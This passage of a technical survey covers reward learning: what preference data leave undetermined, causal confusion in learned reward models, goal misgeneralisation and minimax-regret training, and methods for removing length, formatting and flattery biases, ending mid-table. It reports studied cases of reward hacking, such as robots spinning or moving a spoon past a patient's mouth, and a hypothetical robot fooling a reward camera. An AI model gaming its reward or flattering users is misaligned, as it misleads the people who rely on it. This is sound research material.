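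When designers can list the features, they can check mechanically whether the data separates a cause from a correlate. They write down how much each feature differs within each pair, then look for a change in the weights that would alter no prediction. Here, adding a point to s and taking one from c is such a change. A neural reward model has no agreed list of features, so designers have to write down rival explanations and look for pairs where these predict different preferences. If there are none, they need to choose new comparisons that separate the explanations.

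### What each kind of feedback leaves open

An agent that acts over many steps can earn reward at each of them, which creates further ambiguities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions a learner cannot tell apart, given various kinds of data. They assume the data is unlimited and produced by exactly the process that the learner expects. The reward for a step may depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

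Two changes to a reward function are especially hard to detect. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to every state and adds this to the reward for each step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over a whole episode, the shaping terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, so shaping doesn't change which of two episodes with the same start is better. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, a reward of 1 whichever way a fair coin lands has the same average as a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

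| Feedback | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of an expert who takes every optimal action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of an expert who takes better actions more often, by a known exponential rule | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact total reward of complete episodes | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every start, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
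| Comparisons of complete episodes, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with the same Φ at every start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments nearly everything except their order |

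People's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, we can infer that A is worth one point more to them, whereas if they always choose A, we learn only that A is better. Knowing only the order may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, ranking three delivered crates above two, and two above none, doesn't determine whether a robot should choose a certain two over an even chance of three or none.

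If the environment stays fixed, most of the other sources contain enough information to find an optimal policy, because the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which actions are best. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources narrows the possibilities if each settles something that the other leaves open. But the results for comparisons assume that people judge every possible pair repeatedly, and a dataset containing only large red boxes and small blue ones is far from meeting that assumption.

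### Changing the environment

Ambiguity that did no harm in training can matter once actions have different consequences. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the true reward is 2 for A and 0 for B. An expert's behaviour depends only on the average, which is 1. In a new environment, the same action leads to A 60% of the time, so its true average reward is 1.2. A reward function that assigns −54 to A and 56 to B also averages 1 in training, but it averages −10 in the new environment.

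Skalse and colleagues prove that this is always possible for data that leave redistribution open, which include an expert's behaviour. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. Training fixes one average of the rewards for the possible outcomes, weighted by their training probabilities. The new environment uses different weights. Both sets of weights add up to one, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other, and fixing the first average leaves the second free to take any value. The same reasoning applies separately to every state and action where the probabilities have changed.

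*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns on a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it lands on the square directly to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally to its right, each with probability one third. One reward function could give 1 for each of the three squares, and another could give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so both make going right worthwhile. On a dry floor, the robot always lands on the square directly to its right, so the second reward function gives it −1 for going right.

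A different discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot can go straight to its destination or stop at a depot on the way, and the shaping uses γ = 0.9 and a Φ of 100 at the depot. The robot gains 90 on arriving at the depot and loses 100 one step later. Discounted at 0.9, that loss is worth 90, so the gain and loss cancel. An agent with a discount factor of 0.85 discounts the loss to 85, which makes the depot worth a visit.

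Skalse and Abate measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that an expert's behaviour is always consistent with some pair of reward functions that are 1 apart in the new environment, even if the two environments differ in only one state. These are worst cases, because a tiny change in the probabilities does damage only if the rival reward function contains extreme numbers, like the −54 and 56 above, and a learner biased towards simple reward functions might never pick it. Skalse and Abate accept that such a bias could restore some guarantees if the true reward is simple too. Redistribution also becomes impossible if the designers know that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Comparing whole episodes avoids the problem in principle, because people can see which square the robot landed on, but only if somebody compares episodes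 in which it landed on different squares.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

In the standard experimental demonstration, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues used simulated robots whose true reward they knew. One moved its fingertip to a target, one fed a patient with a spoon, and one scratched a patient's itch. To get behaviour of varying quality, they made a trained expert act at random for anywhere from none to all of the time. They used the true reward to decide 52,326 comparisons between the resulting episodes. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, trained a policy on the reward model, and compared this policy with one trained on the true reward.

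| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Predicted reward, policy trained on reward model / on true reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training episodes, and spinning let the robot reach speeds far beyond any in the data. The feeding robot had learned to reduce the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have reduced the distance. In almost every training episode, the spoon approached the face from the front, where the two measures agree. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved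 the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Removing the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. The more of these *distractor features* remained, the worse it did. Removing them didn't help the feeding robot, whose mistake involved a feature that did affect the true reward. So even when we know which features cause the reward, a model can still get the form of the relationship wrong. The scratching robot kept failing even with perfect labels and every relevant input, until the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether it had scratched the itch.

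When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so only the reward model needed that information.

Mistakes in the labels also made the policies worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% accuracy and less training data. Skalse and colleagues found that mistakes can be informative, but their finding depends on seeing how often people choose each side of the same pair. Here each pair had only one label, so the results do not conflict.

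Adding more data of the same kind, from 780 to 52,326 comparisons, raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but the scratching robot's only from 0% to 1%. The correlations in these datasets were strong but not perfect, so the rare exceptions provided some information to help separate cause from correlate.

Later experiments have reproduced the main finding. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), agents carried a glass of water across a small grid. The water rippled while the agent moved and settled when it stopped. In the training data, agents that went straight to the goal stopped there, so still water predicted success, even though stopping anywhere calms the water. Some training runs learned the intended goal and others learned to favor still water, and the average scores mostly reflected how many runs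 went wrong. The paper also tested three methods for actively choosing which comparisons to request. Only the one Chen and colleagues designed made failure less common, and the statistical evidence for it was fairly weak. The other two often did no better than ordinary preference learning.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found the same failure in robots that search for good plans instead of training a policy. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, generates 256 variations on its plan, and favours those that a learned reward model scores highest. In one test, the reward model was trained on 300 pairs of clips of a robot opening a drawer, labelled by a person, and was 97% accurate on new comparisons. The imitating policy opened the drawer every time. When the planner searched hard for high scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the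 true reward fell by 76%. The same search did better than the imitating policy when it used the true reward instead of the model.

The problem was 55 pairs that the person had marked as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but when they ordered only the pairs the person had decided, it never opened. The planner chooses among nearly identical plans, so the reward model has to rank close cases correctly, and the usual accuracy figure barely measures this. Another reward model for the drawer was 88% accurate on new comparisons, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward on the plans the planner was choosing among.

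In 2022, Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons of the latest policy's own behaviour, but the policy remained poor. Bakshi and Bose got a better result when they used half of 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour, which raised the true reward under hard search from 504 to 834. The tasks and methods differ, so both results may hold. On a window-opening task, harder search helped with every amount of data Bakshi and Bose tried, so optimisation does not always go wrong.

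### When people choose what they judge

Comparisons of text bring in the people who make them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison as a small experiment. For any prompt and pair of answers, there is a choice that a given person would make if asked, and a reward model has to predict such choices for texts that nobody has judged. Learning to do so from existing data requires assumptions, which they take from the study of cause and effect:

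- The recorded label is the choice the person really would make between those answers.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people see and which answers they prefer.
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.
- Preferences depend on the text only through a smaller set of underlying factors, such as truthfulness.
- Every combination of those factors has some chance of appearing.

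The third assumption is unrealistic for raw text, because no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and answers. The last two assumptions are easier to meet and can replace it. The box data violate the last one, since large and blue never occur together, and ordinary datasets can come close to violating it when good qualities tend to occur together.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work this out for UltraFeedback, a dataset that grades answers on several qualities. Suppose the true reward is α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × instruction-following, with α between 0 and 1. If one answer is better on both counts, it wins whatever α is. Only pairs where each answer is better on one count reveal anything about α. If the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

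1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

With no correlation, half the pairs are informative. The share falls to 14% at a correlation of 0.9, 4.5% at 0.99, and zero at 1, as with the boxes. At any correlation below 1, enough data would still determine α, but when the correlation is high, the estimate depends on a small part of the dataset and a few odd labels can shift it.

Letting people write their own prompts breaks the second assumption. Suppose a loader in the warehouse compares only red boxes and prefers the larger one, while a courier compares only blue boxes and prefers the smaller one. A model trained on their pooled choices can fit all of them by learning that large is good in red boxes and bad in blue ones. Neither person cares about colour, but each person's job determined both the boxes they saw and the size they wanted. If the courier is given red boxes, the model will wrongly recommend the larger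 one.

The same thing can happen when people who care most about harmlessness ask a chatbot about dangerous subjects, and people who care most about helpfulness ask it for everyday advice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use these two aims in a case study. The subject of the prompt then predicts which aim decided the label, and the data rarely show how a person with the other aim would have judged the same answers. Assigning prompts to people at random would break this link, but designers who want to predict individual preferences would still have to record who judged what.

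Differences between labellers can also make the cause easier to find. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that data from several labellers can separate the features that matter from the spurious ones if all the labellers respond to every feature that matters and no spurious feature influences all of them. If every labeller favours long answers, the theorem gives no way to tell that length is spurious. The proof also requires enough variation in the data. Even a hundred labellers with different tastes in colour would not help if they saw only large red boxes and small blue ones.

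## Choosing training situations that separate rival explanations

If every training round offers a large red box and a small blue one, designers can add rounds with a large blue box and a small red one. A robot that picks boxes by colour instead of size then loses reward in the new rounds, and training can correct it. But designers often don't know which coincidences their training situations contain. The situations that would expose a coincidence may be rare, and an agent that fails only in those loses little reward on average.

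### One swapped round in a hundred

Suppose the swapped pair appears in 1% of training rounds but in 90% of rounds in the warehouse where the robot will work. The robot always earns 1 for delivering the large box and 0 otherwise. An agent's *regret* in a situation is the gap between the reward it gets and the best reward any policy could get there.

| Robot | Average reward in training | Average reward at work | Highest regret in either kind of round |
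|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the large box and never drops it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Picks the large box but drops it 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Picks the red box and never drops it | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The robot with the wrong goal earns a higher average training reward than the clumsy robot with the right goal, but its maximum regret is much higher than that of either of the other two robots.

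Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal across many *levels*, which are different versions of an environment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy earns a true reward more than C below the maximum. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets later, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. For the boxes, α is 0.01, β is 0.9, and C can be any number below 1.

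Theorem 1 covers ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so the theorem assumes only that it finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with total reward per level scaled to between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that training might settle on pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than β × C short of the best true reward.

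The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Since the others make up only α of training, the policy's average is within α of the best. After the shift, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. This shows that such a policy can pass training, but not that training will find one.

The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. A second program, called the adversary, chooses the mix of levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on that mix. The adversary would give the robot that picks red boxes only swapped rounds. If the robot then learned to pick blue boxes, the adversary would go back to the original rounds.

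Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward after any shift to another mix of the same levels. The adversary could have chosen that mix, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero when the policy can see which level it is in, because it can then act optimally in each one. If the policy can't see everything that matters, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

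Minimising regret works better here than maximising the worst-case reward. In a maze with no path to the goal, every policy gets zero reward, so an adversary looking for low reward could keep choosing that maze without teaching the agent anything. Regret in that maze is zero because no policy could have done better.

### A mouse, some cheese and a missing estimate

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse in 15-by-15 mazes. In the first task, the mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, training levels typically had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that had learned to hoard keys would therefore waste time in the test levels.

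Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mix. The share of distinguishing levels it needed varied by task, at about 10% in the corner and chest tasks and about 1% in the dish task. With fewer, the mouse still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they tried no smaller share.

The regret-based methods kept a store of high-regret levels and trained on those. One of them, ACCEL, also randomly edited stored levels to produce similar ones. At a 1% share, all the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task. The best combination used ACCEL with a solver that calculated the highest possible reward in each maze. It succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

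Few real tasks come with such a solver. Without one, the methods estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. In the chest task, distinguishing levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely earned a high reward there by chance, and the methods underestimated its regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Both regret-based methods began to fail once distinguishing levels became rare enough, except when ACCEL had the solver.

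If the mix contains no distinguishing levels, a method that only replays levels will never find one. In a further experiment, ACCEL could prevent the failure even with such a mix, provided its edits could create distinguishing levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Its designers wouldn't need to know that the corner was the problem, as long as they allowed the program to move the cheese.

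### The reward has to be right in the rare cases

Regret-based training doesn't require anyone to name the proxy goal in advance, but it does need a simulator or some other way to train the agent in situations that distinguish that goal from the true one. It also needs a reward signal that favours the true goal in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there, as Alice's was about lava.

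If the reward is wrong, searching for high regret can reinforce the wrong goal. In the warehouse where a camera gives the reward, suppose that in some rounds every large box is out of reach, but the robot could fill the picture by holding a small box close to the lens. A robot that declines to do this earns 0 where 1 is possible, so its regret is 1. The adversary would pick these rounds, and training on them would teach the robot to fool the camera. The method separates the true goal from a proxy, but it relies on the reward to identify which is the true goal.

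### Links that an agent's own habits create

Even a varied environment can give an agent one-sided data, because the agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine, so it enters the printer room only when it has copying to do. When the corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and makes an unwanted photocopy.

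Suau calls this *policy confounding*. The robot's own routine created the link between being in the printer room and needing copies, and the link disappears when the robot leaves its usual path. The same problem appears in a small test task where an agent in a corridor must collect a key at one end and open a door at the other. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key when it reaches the door, and it can do well by checking only its position. When it starts next to the door without the key, it tries the door anyway.

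Suau found that a standard piece of the training algorithm partly counteracts this. The simplest policy-gradient methods scale each update by the reward that followed an action. Most current methods use the *advantage*, which subtracts the average reward the agent expects from situations it treats as alike. Suppose the agent's internal summary records only its position. For the action of moving right into the door, Suau calculated these values:

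| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Chance of having the key at the door | Expected reward with / without key | Advantage with / without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 / 0 | 0.305 / −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 / 0 | 0.040 / −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 / 0 | 0.006 / −0.994 |

If expected reward scales the updates, trying the door with the key gets a weight of 1 every time, and trying it without the key gets a weight of 0. If the advantage scales them instead, the familiar success soon has almost no effect, and the rare failure produces a large negative update. In general, the advantage contains the factor 1 − P, where P is the share of the agent's experience with situations and actions it treats as alike that comes from that exact pair.

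Subtracting the average matters because real updates use small batches, in which the agent may have had the key on every visit to the door. With unlimited samples, it wouldn't change the update. In three small gridworlds, agents trained on the advantage did well when Suau forced them off their usual paths, while agents trained on expected reward did badly. Larger batches helped the second group in two of the three gridworlds.

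Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the effect. Agents trained this way failed the key task again. Suau did not test GRPO, which also divides its advantages by a standard deviation, but only within the answers to a single question.

The three gridworlds were designed to produce policy confounding, and Suau doesn't claim that an agent trained on advantages is guaranteed to find the true causes. The correction also works only if the agent fails at least occasionally. An agent that never reaches the door without the key gets no negative update for the correction to enlarge, so designers would have to start some episodes next to the door.

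### Choosing which episodes people compare

When the reward comes from human comparisons, designers can also choose which episodes to show people. IMPEC, a method Chen and colleagues designed for this, keeps a range of plausible reward models instead of one. It looks for the episode whose rank would narrow that range the most. A person then compares that episode with others in a single ordered list until its place is clear, and the program inserts it there. If the new episode beats the fifth on the list, it must also beat every episode ranked lower, so one answer supplies many comparisons.

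In the task where still water predicted success and the agent also had to avoid lava, policies averaged a true reward of 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with randomly chosen comparisons. In a task where the goal was usually in one place during training, IMPEC raised the reward from 3.5 to 7.2. IMPEC made little difference in a task where the agent had to find a particular door, and every method did poorly there.

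In a separate test, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs ended with low reward, compared with 6 of 25 for random selection, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Choosing uncertain pairs without building the ordered list also produced 6 low-reward runs out of 25, so the ranking seems to matter at least as much as the choice of questions. On the lava task, random selection needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300, a fivefold difference. Chen and colleagues call it tenfold because they count only the 150 random comparisons IMPEC began with.

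The simulated people in these experiments made few mistakes. With real people, one wrong answer could put an episode in the wrong place on the list and so produce many wrong comparisons. IMPEC also selects only from episodes that already exist. If no recorded agent ever stopped away from the goal, no choice of comparisons could show that still water isn't the aim.

### Removing the false clue by hand

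Some experiments avoid the problem by deleting the misleading information. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight inputs to the usual four in CartPole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The extra inputs revealed the best action during training but were noise during testing. An ordinary agent scored 416 in training and 15 in testing. An agent whose network received only the four original inputs scored 500 in both.

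The researchers describe this as causal feature selection, but they made the selection themselves. They had added the eight inputs and knew which ones to remove, so the agent could not learn a false link or discover that it was false. The experiment shows how much an agent can gain once somebody has identified the false clues, but not how to identify them. That gain is a useful upper limit for methods that have to find the false clues themselves.

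Even this knowledge would often be hard to use. A designer who knows that graders favour long answers can't remove length from a text the way they could remove a sensor reading from an agent's inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs isn't always enough either, as Tien and colleagues found with a feeding robot they trained.

### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

Varied training might also teach an agent how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that under certain conditions it has to. If an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of shifts, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of the environment, along with the probabilities attached to the arrows. Here regret concerns *utility*, the quantity by which we judge the agent's decisions. The theorem assumes that:

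- The agent does well after any change that remaps the values of any of the environment's variables, and after any random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has happened.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that help determine its utility.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single policy is best everywhere.
- We know the utility function, and it stays the same.

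The result holds for almost all environments, since the exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. It covers the variables that directly or indirectly affect utility. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The proof finds the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot guesses whether a closed crate is full or empty and earns 1 for a correct guess. It guesses "empty" when we tell it that all crates now come from supplier A, and "full" when we tell it that someone has filled every crate. We then tell it that a share q of the crates, chosen at random, come from supplier A as usual and that someone has filled the rest. If p is the chance that a crate from A is empty, any given crate now has a q × p chance of being empty.

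An optimal robot switches its guess from "full" to "empty" when the chance that "empty" is correct passes one half. If it switches at q = 5/7, then p × 5/7 = 0.5, so p = 0.7. Repeating the test for supplier B gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the supplier influences what is in the crates. The general proof similarly works backwards from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

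The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most reinforcement learning, including a robot that moves boxes. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) does so. It also applies the result to multi-step tasks where the agent sees only part of the environment. An earlier short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, that the utility function is fully specified, and that we already know which variables the decision directly affects.

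The theorem assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred, which may seem unrealistic. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with an unannounced change is harder, so the theorem also covers an agent that could do it. A more serious limit is that the proof concerns only behaviour. It shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's responses to enough shifts, but the agent's network need not contain a separate model that it consults. We also chose the variables in the reconstructed model.

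The theorem implies that no training method can guarantee low regret across all these shifts unless the training data and the method's built-in assumptions determine the relevant causal structure. Real agents need to cope with far fewer shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect them to have learned a less complete causal model.

The theorem also assumes that the utility function is known, including which variables it depends on. The calculation for supplier A assumed that both kinds of correct guess earn 1. If a correct "empty" earned 2, the robot would switch when the chance of an empty crate passed one third, so the same switch at 5/7 would mean that p was about 0.47. More questions could reveal the rewards in this simple case, but the theorem is not about recovering them.

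A robot that found red boxes under every possible shift would satisfy the theorem with "red" as its utility. It would need an accurate model of what makes boxes red, just as a robot that kept the camera's number high under every shift would need an accurate model of the camera. Richens and Everitt also prove that a good enough causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables. The same model would therefore help an agent pursue either the designers' purpose or a proxy for it.

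## Building reward models that respond to the causes of approval

Designers can't easily lengthen an answer without changing what it says, so reward models for text learn mostly from answers as language models happened to write them. In those answers, careful work and superficial polish tend to appear together. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on 700,000 comparisons. The preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time, so a model that simply preferred the longer answer would agree with most of the labels.

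Formatting can bias a reward model in the same way. If preferred answers more often contain bullet points or bold type, the model can raise its accuracy by giving higher scores to answers that have them. The model can also learn to reward flattery, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

Papers on this problem share a simple causal graph:

- prompt and answer → causal features, such as accuracy and relevance → reward
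- prompt and answer → spurious features, such as length, layout and flattery → reward

The designers want only the causal features to affect the score. The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also has an arrow from the spurious feature to the human label, because raters are biased too. Under this model, length caused some of the approval in the data. It is spurious only because the designers didn't want approval to depend on it, so someone has to decide which features to treat as causal and which as spurious.

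The formal target is *counterfactual invariance*. Let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if the spurious feature had taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to that feature if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for every z and z′

For length, this means an answer would get the same score if its writer had expressed the same content in half as many words. An ordinary dataset contains only one of the two versions, so a training method has to approximate the other or do without it.

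### Answers borrowed from other prompts

RRM, short for "robust reward model", adds comparisons to a dataset without generating any new text. For each prompt, a program takes the preferred and rejected answers and four more answers from two other prompts chosen at random. It labels the new pairs by two rules:

- An answer written for this prompt beats an answer written for another one.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

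For every original comparison, this produces 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six tied. For example, when the question is about boiling eggs, a long, well-formatted answer about tax law loses to a two-line answer about eggs, so length and formatting predict the winner less reliably. To save computation, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million comparisons, including the originals.

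Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's nine-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, RRM raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gains came on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and on safety, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues used each reward model to label a policy's own answers and trained the policy on those labels with direct preference optimisation. They measured its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts, and statistically corrected for answer length. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The ties contributed little, since the win rate without them was still 51.7%.

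Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the extra comparisons remove the arrow from spurious features to the label in the causal graph. But a reward model could fit all the extra comparisons by giving every off-topic answer a score of 0 and scoring on-topic answers by their length. It would make errors only on the original comparisons, where the longer answer is usually preferred.

### Matching the scores across lengths

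Wang and colleagues require the designers to name the spurious feature and measure it in every answer. They then train the reward model on this loss:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + λ × (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher score. The second term is a penalty with weight λ. To compute it, a program sorts the answers into bins, for example by length, and compares the reward model's outputs between bins using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD is based on the largest difference between two groups' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

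The penalty makes the model's output statistically independent of length, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Suppose half the prompts ask for proofs and half for recipes, and a reward model gives +1 to long proofs and short recipes and −1 to short proofs and long recipes. If each kind of prompt gets equal numbers of long and short answers, both length bins contain the same mixture of +1 and −1. The penalty is then zero, even though changing any answer from long to short, or the reverse, would change its score.

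Making scores independent of length can also remove real differences in quality. If long answers in the dataset are better on average, they should score higher on average. A "conditional" version of the method partly allows for this by comparing long preferred answers only with short preferred answers, and long rejected answers only with short rejected ones.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one test, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer 80% of the time and at the start of the rejected answer the other 20%. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers used the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The experiment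 shows that the method can weaken a verbal habit, but because the user had suggested the correct answer in these prompts, it doesn't show that the policy would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

Another test used reviews in which one subject, such as food, accompanied every positive rating in training. For restaurant reviews that mention price, the conditional method cut a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised the policy's accuracy from 71% to 99%. For film reviews that mention music, it cut the bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional version removed less of the bias in those film reviews but raised accuracy to 88%. Designers who use the method therefore have to check what else the penalty has removed.

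### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, which starts from the causal features instead. For each question, a large language model called the oracle lists five attributes that a good answer should have. For each attribute, the oracle then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on that attribute and the rejected answer to make it better, trying to leave everything else unchanged.

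One question in the dataset asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer gives greenhouse gases and land use, explains how each warms the planet, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a similar table without the explanations and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The oracle lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, and its edits produce comparisons like these:

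| Better answer | Worse answer | Which is longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferred answer | Original rejected answer | The better one |
| Original preferred answer | Same answer, now claiming that the gases "make the sky brighter" | Nearly equal |
| Original preferred answer | Same table with its descriptions left blank | The better one |
| Rejected answer with the heat-trapping mechanism added | Original rejected answer | The better one |
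| Rejected answer in fewer words | Original rejected answer | The worse one |

A reward model that only counts words would get the original comparison right, but it would have no basis for ranking the accurate answer above the one about a brighter sky, and it would get the last comparison wrong.

Crome also needs comparisons that train the reward model to ignore spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues make these by putting two existing answers under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. For example, they put two answers about a Renaissance comedy under a question about programming serial ports. They use existing answers because it is difficult to rewrite an answer so that only irrelevant features change, since a paraphrase can alter the meaning.

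If d is the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss is −log σ(d) when the first answer should win and −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)] when the two should tie.

| Score difference d | Loss if the first answer should win | Loss if the answers should tie |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

Suppose a reward model initially gives the accurate answer and the brighter-sky answer the same score, for a loss of 0.69 on either question. Scoring the accurate answer two points above the other would reduce the loss to 0.13 when the question is about global warming, but raise it to 1.13 when the question is about serial ports. The model therefore gets the lowest loss by rewarding accuracy about the climate only when somebody has asked about it.

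The ties have the same loophole as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues explain that a model favouring bullet points will learn from ties to favour bullet points only in relevant answers. The edited pairs have to correct the remaining bias, and they depend on the oracle's judgement. The oracle counted format as a cause of quality, which is reasonable when the user has asked for a table, although Liu and colleagues treat format as an artefact. It also listed omitting essential details as a way to increase conciseness. An edit that followed this advice would train the reward model to prefer a less useful answer.

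Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with their own run of RRM. All three were built from Gemma-2-9b-it and trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the oracle. The last two rows of this table give results for policies, and the other rows give results for the reward models.

| Measure | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
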